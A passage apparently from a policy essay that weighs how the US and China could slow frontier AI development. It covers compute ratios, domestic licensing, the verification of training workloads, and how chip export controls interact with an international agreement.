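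Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could accept a slowdown because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If American companies could use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research, they would still have 1.35 units for it. China would use 0.64 units if it devoted 64% of its compute to this research, as the uncapped company does in Dean and Larsen's example.

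But five equal American companies would have only 0.27 units each, while China might combine all its compute in one project. Parrack considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail. The American companies could pool their research in response, but that would require much closer cooperation than an agreement to slow down and would raise further questions under competition law.

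If the United States required every developer to get a licence before a large training run, an American company could not escape the limit by refusing to sign the agreement. Lifland points out that regulators would still have to make sure that nobody was training models on hidden compute. US licensing would also not cover developers in China.

An international agreement could include them, but verification would be harder. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong post, concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could later let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make the treaty less costly.

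Amodei does not insist that democracies finish coordinating among themselves before they seek a global agreement. In June, the Anthropic Institute had said, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a full pause would require several well-resourced developers "in multiple countries" to stop and verify that the others had stopped. A slowdown can start with fewer members because they lose their lead more gradually.

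Lifland and his co-authors also think it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand it internationally. Larsen and Dean expect that the year gained through their compute cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to establish a more durable system. Whether democracies can manage alone depends on how long the safety work takes and how much they can slow everyone else. Their lead may be enough if the work takes only a few months, but if it takes years, they need either controls that keep working or an agreement that includes China.

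These two approaches may conflict. Chip controls give China a reason to build its own supply and to distrust an American proposal for joint restraint. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for a verified slowdown, just as the Montreal Protocol's richer members paid poorer countries to join. But relaxing them would let China catch up faster if the agreement later broke down.
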